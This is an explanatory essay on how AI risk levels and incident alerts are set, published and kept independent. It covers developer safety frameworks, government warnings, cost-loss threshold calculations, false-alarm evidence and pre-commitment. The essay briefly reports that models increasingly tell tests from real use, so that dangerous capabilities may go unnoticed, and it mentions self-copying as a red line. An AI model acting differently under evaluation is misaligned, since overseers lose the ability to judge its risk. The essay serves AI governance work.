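# Risk levels and incident alerts for AI systems: how to set, publish and revise them, and how to keep them independent

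## What risk levels and incident alerts are, and who issues them for AI

A risk level is a published category that indicates how much danger something poses. Governments and scientific agencies have long issued risk levels for terrorism, volcanoes, famine and epidemics, usually as a word, a colour or a number on a short scale. AI developers took up the practice in 2023, when the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish rules that sort their own models by how dangerous they could be. An incident alert is a notice to authorities, affected parties or the public about a single event, past or ongoing, in which an AI system has caused harm or broken through a limit that its operator set.

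A threshold is the stated condition at which one risk level gives way to the next. It can be expressed in words, such as "the model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon", or in numbers, such as "the model adds more than one in ten thousand to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack". Some designers add an early-warning threshold below the dangerous point to leave time to act before a model reaches it. The level-setter is the person or body that decides which level applies.

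### A model, a situation, an event

A company that rates its new model "High" for cyberattacks describes one product, while a national terrorism level describes a whole situation: who wants to attack, what they can do, and how well the country could stop them. For example, the header of *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), a page from Britain's domestic security service, MI5, shows the terrorism level as the single word "SUBSTANTIAL", next to a number to call about an imminent threat.

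A model's risk level and the danger to the public can change separately. If a developer finishes a far more dangerous model but keeps it on its own computers, the model's level rises while the danger to the public hardly changes. The danger to the public can also grow during six months without a new model, because criminals have learned to use the old ones. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, point out that society accepts risk from all the AI companies together, while scholars tend to study one company's procedures at a time. Adding up the companies' separate levels would not give the total risk, since their systems may also interact.

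A model's risk level can describe either what the model can do or how much harm to expect from its use, given its safeguards and the attackers who actually exist. As a hypothetical example, suppose a certain kind of attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, and unrestricted access to a new model would raise that chance to 5 in 1,000. If the developer's safeguards remove nine tenths of the increase, the model adds 0.4 in 1,000 to the yearly chance instead of 4 in 1,000, even though its capability is unchanged. If someone steals the model and runs it without the safeguards, it adds the full 4 in 1,000.

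Caputo and colleagues define their "risk tiers" by expected harm, but they report that most AI risk management has relied on capability tests. They note that these tests are relatively simple to run and don't require the tester to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. But the tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, may miss dangers if the model's skills are uneven, and don't account for what happens if safeguards fail. Estimating expected harm requires information about attackers and defences that a developer may not have, so Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes provide it.

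The lower bound has become less reassuring since then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. It also describes how several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such precautions rest on a failure to rule out danger, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that a model is dangerous.

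Alerts follow a different schedule from risk levels. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, 80% more than in the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The number of warnings is a poor measure of the threat level because it could rise with more attacks, better detection or a lower threshold for sending a warning.

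### The scales that AI developers use

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025). The dates identify the versions, since companies often rewrite these documents.

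| Developer | Levels | Who decides | What a level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open new ones. | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels: abilities that could bring severe harm if nothing mitigates them. Alert thresholds: test results that flag a level as near. | Internal governance councils | Alert threshold: closer analysis and a response plan, with security and deployment measures to match |
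| Anthropic | Capability thresholds by domain, plus ratings in words, such as "very low", for the risk that remains | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards, and a Risk Report that argues why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Meta | Moderate, High, Critical: how far the model would help carry out a catastrophic scenario | Senior company leadership | High: no release until the risk comes down to Moderate. Critical: development stops |

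The same word can mean different things in different rows. OpenAI can release a model rated High if its safeguards are good enough, because the rating describes what the model could do without them. At Meta, a High rating bars release, because it already accounts for whether safeguards reduce the risk. Comparing the two companies' High ratings therefore doesn't show which model is more dangerous. Caputo and colleagues complain that such differences make developers hard to compare, and they want a common standard, though they grant that the variety has allowed useful experimentation.

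The upper thresholds also measure different things. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, quotes two of them. Anthropic's concerns giving "moderately resourced state programs" substantial help with weapons, while OpenAI's concerns the development of "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Because Anthropic's threshold depends on who receives the help and OpenAI's on what the help produces, a model might cross either one without crossing the other.

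Google DeepMind's "alert threshold" is an early-warning threshold that prompts the company's own staff to look more closely when it is reached, and is unrelated to incident alerts. Anthropic's verbal ratings, which appear in documents such as its Risk Report of August 2026, describe the risk that remains after safeguards and are not capability thresholds. The ratings have no stated boundary between, for example, "very low" and "low".

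In every row, the developer sets the level for its own product. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of who sets these levels an important political question, which governments currently leave to the companies by not regulating. Part of the reason is practical. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government is trying to catch up (CNAS, 2025).

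### Governments: many warnings, no general level

News searches reaching into November 2026 turn up no government that publishes a general threat level for AI.

Germany has the closest thing to a risk level for AI. *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), rates the country's IT security as "tense to critical", up from "tense". ZDFheute's *BSI-Lagebericht sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI* reports that the agency attributes the change to worrying progress in using AI to find software flaws automatically. The agency now counts an average of 160 new flaws a day, 35% more than a year earlier. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, added that defenders had an average of 61 days to close a known flaw before attackers used it in 2024, and eight days in the second quarter of 2026. This is a real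 situation level backed by figures, but it covers only cyber security, with AI as one cause among others. It is also published once a year for a period that has already ended, so it can't show whether this week is worse than last.

Britain has instead set up a body to assess AI threats, while the government decides how to respond. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will use all available sources to separate real AI threats from hype, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* adds that it will pool expertise from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. One aim is to stop agencies from issuing conflicting assessments. McCallum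 gave the most weight to the possibility that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, which he said had not yet happened, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

Press reports of the launch mention no public level. MI5 could probably produce one if ministers asked. This is its third such centre, and the first already sets the British terrorism level.

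Other official warnings come as lists or prose. The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks to the country, treats each risk separately. *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* (IBTimes UK) reports that the register gained seven entries in July 2026, including cyberattacks on water supplies and police communications that ministers linked to better AI tools. In June the intelligence agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses were months rather than years away. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) calls the statement rare.

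A written statement can explain its reasons, and the Five Eyes statement also advised upgrading old systems and limiting access to critical ones. But it has no fixed scale. If the same agencies issue another statement next year in slightly different words, a company's security chief will have to guess whether they think the danger has grown. A risk level would make that clear. It is less clear whether a single level for AI would be worth having, because it would have to combine cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control, which call for different actions from different people. The German rating makes sense partly because it covers only one domain.

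### Two calls for earlier warning

The idea that governments need a standing way to learn about AI dangers early is a few years old. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed that developers and US agencies share findings about AI abilities with both useful and dangerous applications, much as security researchers report a software flaw privately so that others can fix it. The Federation of American Scientists published a related plan for an early warning system. According to the plan, the federal office that received developers' mandatory reports had neither the task nor the resources to coordinate a response, and no one was clearly responsible for responding to particular AI-powered threats.

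Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, told a summit in Canberra on 14 September 2026 that Australia has an early warning system for cyber threats but has not yet formalised one for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). She wanted security agencies to work with AI companies to identify risks early, but the remarks Xinhua reported did not describe how a warning system would be designed. Her comparison with cyber security suggests alerts more than risk levels, since her agency already sends out thousands of warnings about particular cyber activity. On the same day Andrew Charlton, a junior minister, responded to statements by the heads of AI companies by saying that he did not want to leave the guardrails for AI to the companies or to the superpowers.

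Hersman's proposal for the United States, published on 15 July 2026, is much more detailed. It grew out of an episode that began on 12 June, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the grounds and restored access on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman describes a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a standing body where government and companies would exchange classified information.

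The argument for sharing information in both directions is that companies and intelligence agencies each know things the other does not. Companies see suspicious users, high-risk prompts and what their models can do. Intelligence agencies know which groups are seeking which weapons, and a company needs that knowledge to judge whether a capability matters in practice. But a developer that shares a finding relevant to weapons may break export-control rules, so saying nothing can be safer. Hersman proposes a centre that would start with biological risks, where there is no established channel, and later cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. It would evaluate models under classified conditions, take reports of malicious use from companies and pass on warning data in a crisis. It could not use what companies tell it to punish them, and it would not take identifiable user logs.

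The plan contains no public threat level. Its main products would stay secret, with "tear line" versions at a lower classification for wider sharing. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA proposes regular meetings that would each produce an assessment of the most plausible scenarios, also classified. The clearinghouse proposed in a US executive order of 2 June 2026 comes closer to the public. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), it would coordinate how government and critical industries find, confirm and patch software flaws. This again concerns particular flaws rather than the overall level of danger.

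### Independence and pre-commitment

Independence means that whoever sets or reviews a risk level is free from those who stand to gain or lose from the result. It involves four separate questions, and a body can do well on some and badly on others.

- Who measures? Someone has to run the tests or gather the intelligence, and whoever controls the evidence limits what everyone else can conclude.
- Who decides? The level-setter may be a company executive, an official or a panel, and it matters who can appoint and dismiss them.
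- Who pays? A reviewer whose next contract depends on the company under review has a reason to be gentle.
- Who may publish? A reviewer who reaches an unwelcome conclusion and cannot print it does little for anyone outside the room.

For the scales in the table, the answer to all four questions is the developer, with qualifications where outsiders take part in the testing. The *International AI Safety Report* works differently. Its writing team had full discretion over the content, the panel of government nominees gave only technical feedback, and the text is public, so the report is strong on deciding and publishing. It has little to do with measuring, because Bengio and colleagues synthesise other people's research. They also make no specific policy recommendations and assign no levels. Hersman's centre would have nearly the opposite strengths. It would have excellent access to evidence,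 but the companies would sit in its governing structure, share its costs and lend it staff. That seems a reasonable arrangement for getting companies to share secrets, but it would be a bad one for a body that had to announce publicly that one of those companies had built something too dangerous to release.

Pre-commitment means deciding something before the case arises, so that departing from it later is visible or has consequences. Caputo and colleagues see this as much of the purpose of risk tiers, because managers who set them must state in advance which levels are unacceptable and how they will respond.

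- The definition: what the level is about, for instance help to a novice with a biological weapon, and whether it counts safeguards.
- The threshold: how much help, on what evidence, moves the model up a level.
- The consequence: what the developer or government must then do, or stop doing.
- The procedure for revision: who may change the definition, threshold or consequence, with what notice and what reasons.

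Leaving any one of them open weakens the others. If the threshold is firm but the definition is loose, a developer can respond to a bad test result by deciding that the test measured the wrong thing. If no consequence is attached to a higher level, raising the level informs people but doesn't require anyone to act. And if the company can rewrite the whole document in the week before a launch, it can drop any commitment that has become inconvenient. Almost nothing was in place during the June episode. On Hersman's account, there was no standard process, and government and industry had to settle the rules after the models were already out.

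Committing to thresholds in advance can partly make up for a lack of independence in whoever sets the risk level. A company that judges its own model has less room to judge it leniently if it published a numerical threshold a year earlier and outsiders can repeat the measurement. But someone still has to choose the tests and interpret the results, so pre-commitment can't fully replace independence. People who set thresholds early also know less than they will later, so some thresholds will turn out to be too high or too low.

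## Defining the levels and placing the thresholds

Anyone designing a scale for AI risk has to choose what the levels measure, how many there are, whether numbers or expert judgement separate them, and how far below the dangerous point the first warning should come.

### What the levels measure

Most AI developers rate a model's capability, but a scale could rest on other things. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguished four kinds of threshold:

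- A training compute threshold is a number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.
- A capability threshold names an ability, together with the safeguards that are adequate for a model that has it.
- A red line names an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, such as copying itself without human approval.
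- A risk threshold states a probability and a severity of harm.

In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 invited experts took part, scoring up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Few defended compute as a measure of danger. It is easy to count and outsiders can verify it, but newer training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Respondents agreed that nobody should judge a risk unacceptable on compute alone (a mean score of 1.20). They gave some support to using it to pick out models for closer testing (0.68), although those from the private sector leaned slightly against this.

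Caputo and colleagues base their levels on expected harm, which they would quantify wherever the evidence allows. Where the estimates are too uncertain, they would use scenarios instead. The top level would mean that a harmful scenario had fully occurred, and a lower level would mean that parts of it had appeared. They would use capabilities only where scenarios don't work either. Loss of control is one of their hard cases because the possible outcomes vary so much that the severity of the harm is difficult to estimate.

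A scale can also count events that have already happened, as famine classifications do with hunger and deaths. Among AI risks, this approach suits cyberattacks best. Caputo and colleagues expect minor harms to appear before major ones, since attackers will exploit weak systems before hardened ones, and existing reporting channels will pick up many of the attacks. An engineered epidemic might not be preceded by smaller events, in which case the first event counted would already be a disaster.

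Developers also differ on whether to measure danger in absolute terms or relative to what is already available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies several frameworks that use a relative measure. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

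There is a reasonable argument for relative thresholds, which count only the risk a model adds to that from models already released. If a rival's model already gives terrorists the same help, withholding a new one prevents little harm. But suppose ten developers release models one after another, each adding 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. If the threshold is an addition of 1 in 1,000, no developer crosses it, yet the total rises by 5 in 1,000. A designer who allows relative thresholds should therefore also publish the total and set a limit on it.

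### One threshold for each action

The number of levels should depend on how many different things people can do about the danger. To see why, start with a single action. Call its cost C, the loss it would avoid L, and the probability of that loss p. Acting costs C whether or not the harm would have come. Doing nothing costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore the better choice when C is less than pL, or

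p > C/L.

Meteorologists have for decades compared the cost of protective action (C) with the loss it would prevent (L). Action is justified when the probability of the event exceeds C/L, so if C is 2 and L is 100, the threshold is 2%. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) cites a 1952 source for such "cost-loss" decisions and gives evacuation as an example.

Alarms raised at exactly the two per cent threshold will be false 49 times out of 50, but raising them is still right because one disaster costs as much as 50 precautions. A record of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that a level-setter is incompetent or timid.

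With several possible actions, each step up needs its own comparison. Suppose closer monitoring costs 0.1 and would avoid 10 of the loss of 100. It is worth doing once p passes 1%. If restricting access to the model costs a further 2 and avoids a further 40, the threshold for that step is 5%. If withholding the model costs another 20 and avoids the remaining 50, the threshold is 40%. Three actions give three thresholds and four levels, including one that calls for no special action. A fifth level would not correspond to any change in action, and a scale with such levels tends to become vague, as the American colour-coded scale for terrorism did.

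Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues had fairly weak views on the number of levels. They wanted a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), with developers reducing risk between the two until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Yet they were neutral on a statement that proposed such a pair of thresholds (0.02), and only mildly favoured more than two (0.50). It seems better to choose the number of levels by starting from the available actions than by polling people.

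### A level-setter with something to lose

Now suppose that the level-setter is a developer. Raising the alarm costs it an extra 3 in delayed sales and bad publicity, on top of the ordinary cost of 2. It also bears only half the loss, because the other half falls on strangers. The developer compares a cost of 2 + 3 = 5 with an expected loss of 50p, so its threshold is

(2 + 3)/50 = 10%.

The right threshold for society is still 2%, because much of the developer's private cost isn't a cost to society. Customers who can't buy from this developer may buy from another. If the probability of harm is 8%, the expected loss is 8 and the precaution costs 2, but the developer stays quiet. Even an honest company that read the evidence correctly would make the same choice if it considered only its own costs.

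Removing the private cost alone would lower the developer's threshold from 10% to 4%. Making the developer liable for the whole loss, but leaving the private cost in place, would lower the threshold to 5%. Only both changes together would bring it back to 2%.

Officials can also set the threshold too low. Suppose an official bears only a quarter of the cost of acting, 0.5, and would suffer blame worth 25 on top of the full loss of 100 if a disaster came without warning. That official's threshold is 0.5/125, or 0.4%, which will produce many alarms that aren't worth their cost. Independence from the AI companies doesn't solve this problem. An outside reviewer on a fixed salary may bear neither the cost nor the loss. The calculation then gives no threshold, so someone has to write one down for the reviewer to apply.

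This all assumes that whoever sets the level estimates p fairly. Respondents doubted that too. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire never asked whether thresholds were a good idea.

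### What false alarms do to the next warning

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm as a separate event. If people learn from false alarms to ignore warnings, each false alarm also makes the next warning less effective, and C should include that damage. Most of the evidence on how much to add comes from American weather warnings.

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a ratio of 74% over five years.

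In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to compare tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 across places with different false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. The evidence is indirect, because they observed casualties and not whether people took shelter.

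Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within about a month of 17 weather events to ask what people had done. They completed 804 interviews, but only 11% of the sampled households responded. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, so it's unclear how the false alarms were changing their behaviour. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between actual false-alarm ratios and protective action. Surprisingly, people there who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

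In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms between groups of participants, who decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Each participant had a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and paid a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. Decisions were worse when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, while lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance with the advice and the quality of decisions.

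These studies suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but not enough to justify waiting for near-certainty when setting a level. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about equal size, and concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters nonetheless later adopted "a higher threshold for warning" with no change in skill, which meant fewer false alarms and more missed storms.

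Narrowing a warning is often better than raising its threshold. Between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings, at an annual cost of $2.7 billion, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. When a warning covers only the area around the storm, most people in the county can carry on as normal. An AI alert that names the affected software, or goes only to laboratories that synthesise DNA, reduces C in the same way.

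The LeClerc and Joslyn result is also a reason to publish the estimated probability beside the level. A hospital and a games company face different costs and losses, so no single threshold suits both, but each can use the probability to set its own. Publishing the probability also lets outsiders see whether a low level reflects a low estimate of the danger or a high threshold for raising the level.

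AI risk levels are harder to check than tornado warnings, because everyone knows by evening whether the tornado came. When a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon, and no attack follows, nobody learns whether the alarm was false or the safeguards worked. A designer can make some levels checkable by attaching an observable prediction and a time period to them, such as "we expect criminals to use this technique within six months", but this won't help much for the rarest and worst harms.

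### Numbers or expert judgement

Other dangerous industries often set risk thresholds as numbers. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. American nuclear operators, for instance, must show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in 1,000,000.

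A limit on the risk from each reactor doesn't cap the total risk, which grows with the number of reactors. A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the first limit, should expect one case of core damage a century. A limit per AI model has the same problem, and developers release models far more often than utilities build reactors.

Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. Behrens and Özcan describe how it asks each operator for a safety case, a reasoned argument that the operator has identified the hazards and that the cost of reducing the risk further would be disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator then uses expert judgement to assess each plant individually, but the company has to supply the proof.

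AI developers have neither the American numbers nor the British regulator. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in other industries. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject of a criterion, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

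Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. On the part of the assessment that covers thresholds, the same company would score only 39%, perhaps because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

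Measurable thresholds were rare:

- Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on stating risk thresholds in numbers. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were typical, with no account of what counts as meaningful.
- No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be.
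- No company scored above 10% on numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which is met when a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. Outsiders could disagree about how to measure this, but the threshold is specific. Google DeepMind has made its threshold for AI research less specific. It once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but later replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

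These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. A company also gains points for having a threshold, even one set far too high to catch anything. SaferAI isn't fully independent either. Some of the scorers had helped write the model framework behind the criteria, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. SaferAI published its reasons for each score, so readers can check for favouritism. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, so its score of 34% is out of date.

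There are serious arguments that AI science is too immature for numerical thresholds. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that reliable ways to estimate AI risk are lacking (1.23) and that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). If two competent teams put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from the same model at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, anyone applying a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would still have to decide whose estimate to use. Developers can also game a numerical threshold by training a model or choosing a test so that the result falls just below it. If crossing the threshold triggers an automatic pause, the staff who produce the estimate will feel pressure to keep it low.

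Interim thresholds can be revised as the science improves. Caputo and colleagues argue that even imperfect risk management could prevent serious harms, and that trying to write a standard shows where research is needed. The cost-loss rule gives a stronger reason to write thresholds down. A developer that weighs the danger and releases a model without further precautions has acted as if p were below C/L. It is therefore using a threshold, whether or not it has written one down, and nobody can correct that threshold unless they can see it.

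I would not rely too much on "can be revised", because that reply holds only if the rules for revision are hard to bend. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, a model whose cyber abilities exceeded them.

The immaturity argument is also much stronger for some numbers than for others. Testers can repeat measurements of how often attackers get past a safeguard, or how many steps of a laboratory procedure a model gets right, and developers could set thresholds on those today. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe takes expert judgement, and the estimate should be published as a range with reasons. Crossing a threshold on that range should lead to closer examination, not a ban. The survey's respondents roughly agreed, strongly supporting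 further scrutiny of a system that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49) and remaining neutral on strict rules against deploying it (0.00).

### Room for early warning

How far an early-warning threshold should sit below the dangerous point depends on how fast the measured ability grows, how often the developer tests, and how long the safeguards take to build.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some open-ended measure, such as the length of task it can complete. Scores double every four months, the developer tests every three months, and new safeguards take three months to prepare. In the worst case, a model crosses the early-warning threshold just after a test, so six months pass before the safeguards are ready. In that time the score grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The early-warning threshold should therefore be no higher than 100/2.8, or about 35.

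Tests give only a lower bound on ability, so the margin must also cover any ability they miss. If determined users could get 50% more out of the model than the testers did, the threshold would drop from 35 to about 24. Testing every month instead of every three months would raise it to about 33. Frequent tests can therefore partly replace a wide margin. Outsiders can't tell whether a margin is wide enough unless a company states how often it tests, but seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored made little or no commitment to a testing schedule. Naver, a South Korean company, is an exception and promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

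Models that turn out to be harmless will often cross a low early-warning threshold. A low threshold is still justified if the first response is minor, such as more testing, but these false alarms matter a great deal if the first response is to stop a launch. Designers should also keep some distance between the score that raises a level and the score that lowers it, so that small variations in test results don't move the level back and forth.

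The calculation assumes steady growth, but some abilities may appear suddenly between one model and the next. Even a threshold of 24 gives no warning of those, so a developer would need to have the safeguards ready before it trains the larger model.

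## Committing in advance to thresholds and their consequences

A developer that publishes a threshold and its consequence is promising to carry out that consequence later, when it may be under much more pressure than it is today. Whether others should believe the promise depends largely on what the developer would lose by breaking it.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the classic account, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* traces Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize in economics to the research that paper started.

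One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it announces that it won't pay for dams to protect any. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are standing, the government will choose to protect them rather than let them flood. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. A law against building there would have saved the cost of the houses and the dams.

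Nobody in this story is ignorant or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that the government knows exactly what its actions will do. The plan fails because people act early on what they expect the government to do later. With two periods, call the government's policies π₁ and π₂, people's decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. The best plan chooses π₂ so that

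∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The first two terms are the later policy's effects in its own period. The last term is its effect on people's earlier decisions, which they made expecting that policy. By the second period those decisions (x₁) have already been made, so a government that reconsiders its policy at that point leaves out the last term. Its choice matches the best plan only if that term is zero.

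If an AI developer's investors and customers expect it to release its next model whatever the tests show, they will lend money and sign contracts on that basis. By the time the test results arrive, the developer will need the revenue from the release, which makes it harder to withhold the model if the results are bad.

Regulators face the same problem. Kydland and Prescott point out that letting everyone copy an existing invention would be efficient, but few would seriously propose it, because patents give inventors a reason to invent. Similarly, a government that receives a frank report of a dangerous model is tempted to use the report against the company that sent it, but if it did, the next company would stay silent. This is a good reason for Hersman's rule that her proposed threat centre could not punish companies based on what they tell it.

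### How much a broken promise has to cost

How strong a commitment has to be depends on how much the developer could later gain by breaking it. For example, releasing a model might be worth 4 to its developer when the expected harm is 6, so the developer plans to hold the model back and publishes a threshold that commits it to doing so. A year later, it has borrowed money for data centres and promised the model to large customers, and a rival is about to launch. The money already spent is gone either way, but the developer still has to meet its debts and contracts, and release is now worth 9. The expected harm is still 6, so release now beats holding back by 3, and the promise binds only if the developer would lose more than 3 by breaking it.

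That case is easy because the developer counts all of the harm as its own loss. If it bears only half, it compares 9 with 3, and the penalty for breaking the promise has to be more than 6. The penalty also has to be likely. A fine of 10 that a regulator has a one in four chance of imposing costs 2.5 on average, which is too little to deter even the developer that counts all the harm. At those odds, the fine would have to be more than 12.

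A credible penalty also matters before anyone is tempted. Investors who believe the developer will hold back will lend less against an early launch, so the value of release may never reach 9.

Four things can supply the cost:

- **Law.** This is potentially the strongest, because a developer can't cancel a law when it becomes inconvenient. But it covers only what legislators wrote down. OpenAI keeps two documents partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. A promise that appears only in the second document has less law behind it.
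- **Contract.** A lender, insurer or large customer could demand its money back if the developer releases a model above the threshold. Courts enforce contracts, but the parties can also agree to waive a clause, and a lender that profits from the launch might be glad to. The people who would suffer the harm aren't parties to the contract.
- **Published record.** Anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did. The price of a broken promise is bad press and perhaps the loss of some staff, which is hard to predict and often small. Still, law and contract both depend on a record, since a court can't enforce a promise that nobody wrote down.
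- **Outside veto.** Someone else has to agree before the developer goes ahead. This can be very strong, because a person with no stake in the launch doesn't feel the pull of the 9. It requires real independence, access to the evidence, and power over the release itself as well as over the risk level.

In the United States, a government veto over AI model releases is in dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he had publicly argued since June 2026 for the government to have this power. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in his newsletter, thezvi. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a release.

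### A default with room for judgement

A fixed rule may turn out to be wrong when it is applied, and full discretion brings back the problem of the flood plain. Guided discretion is a middle way. A published rule sets the default level, and the level-setter may depart from that level if it gives its reasons. Bank regulators have a detailed version of this approach.

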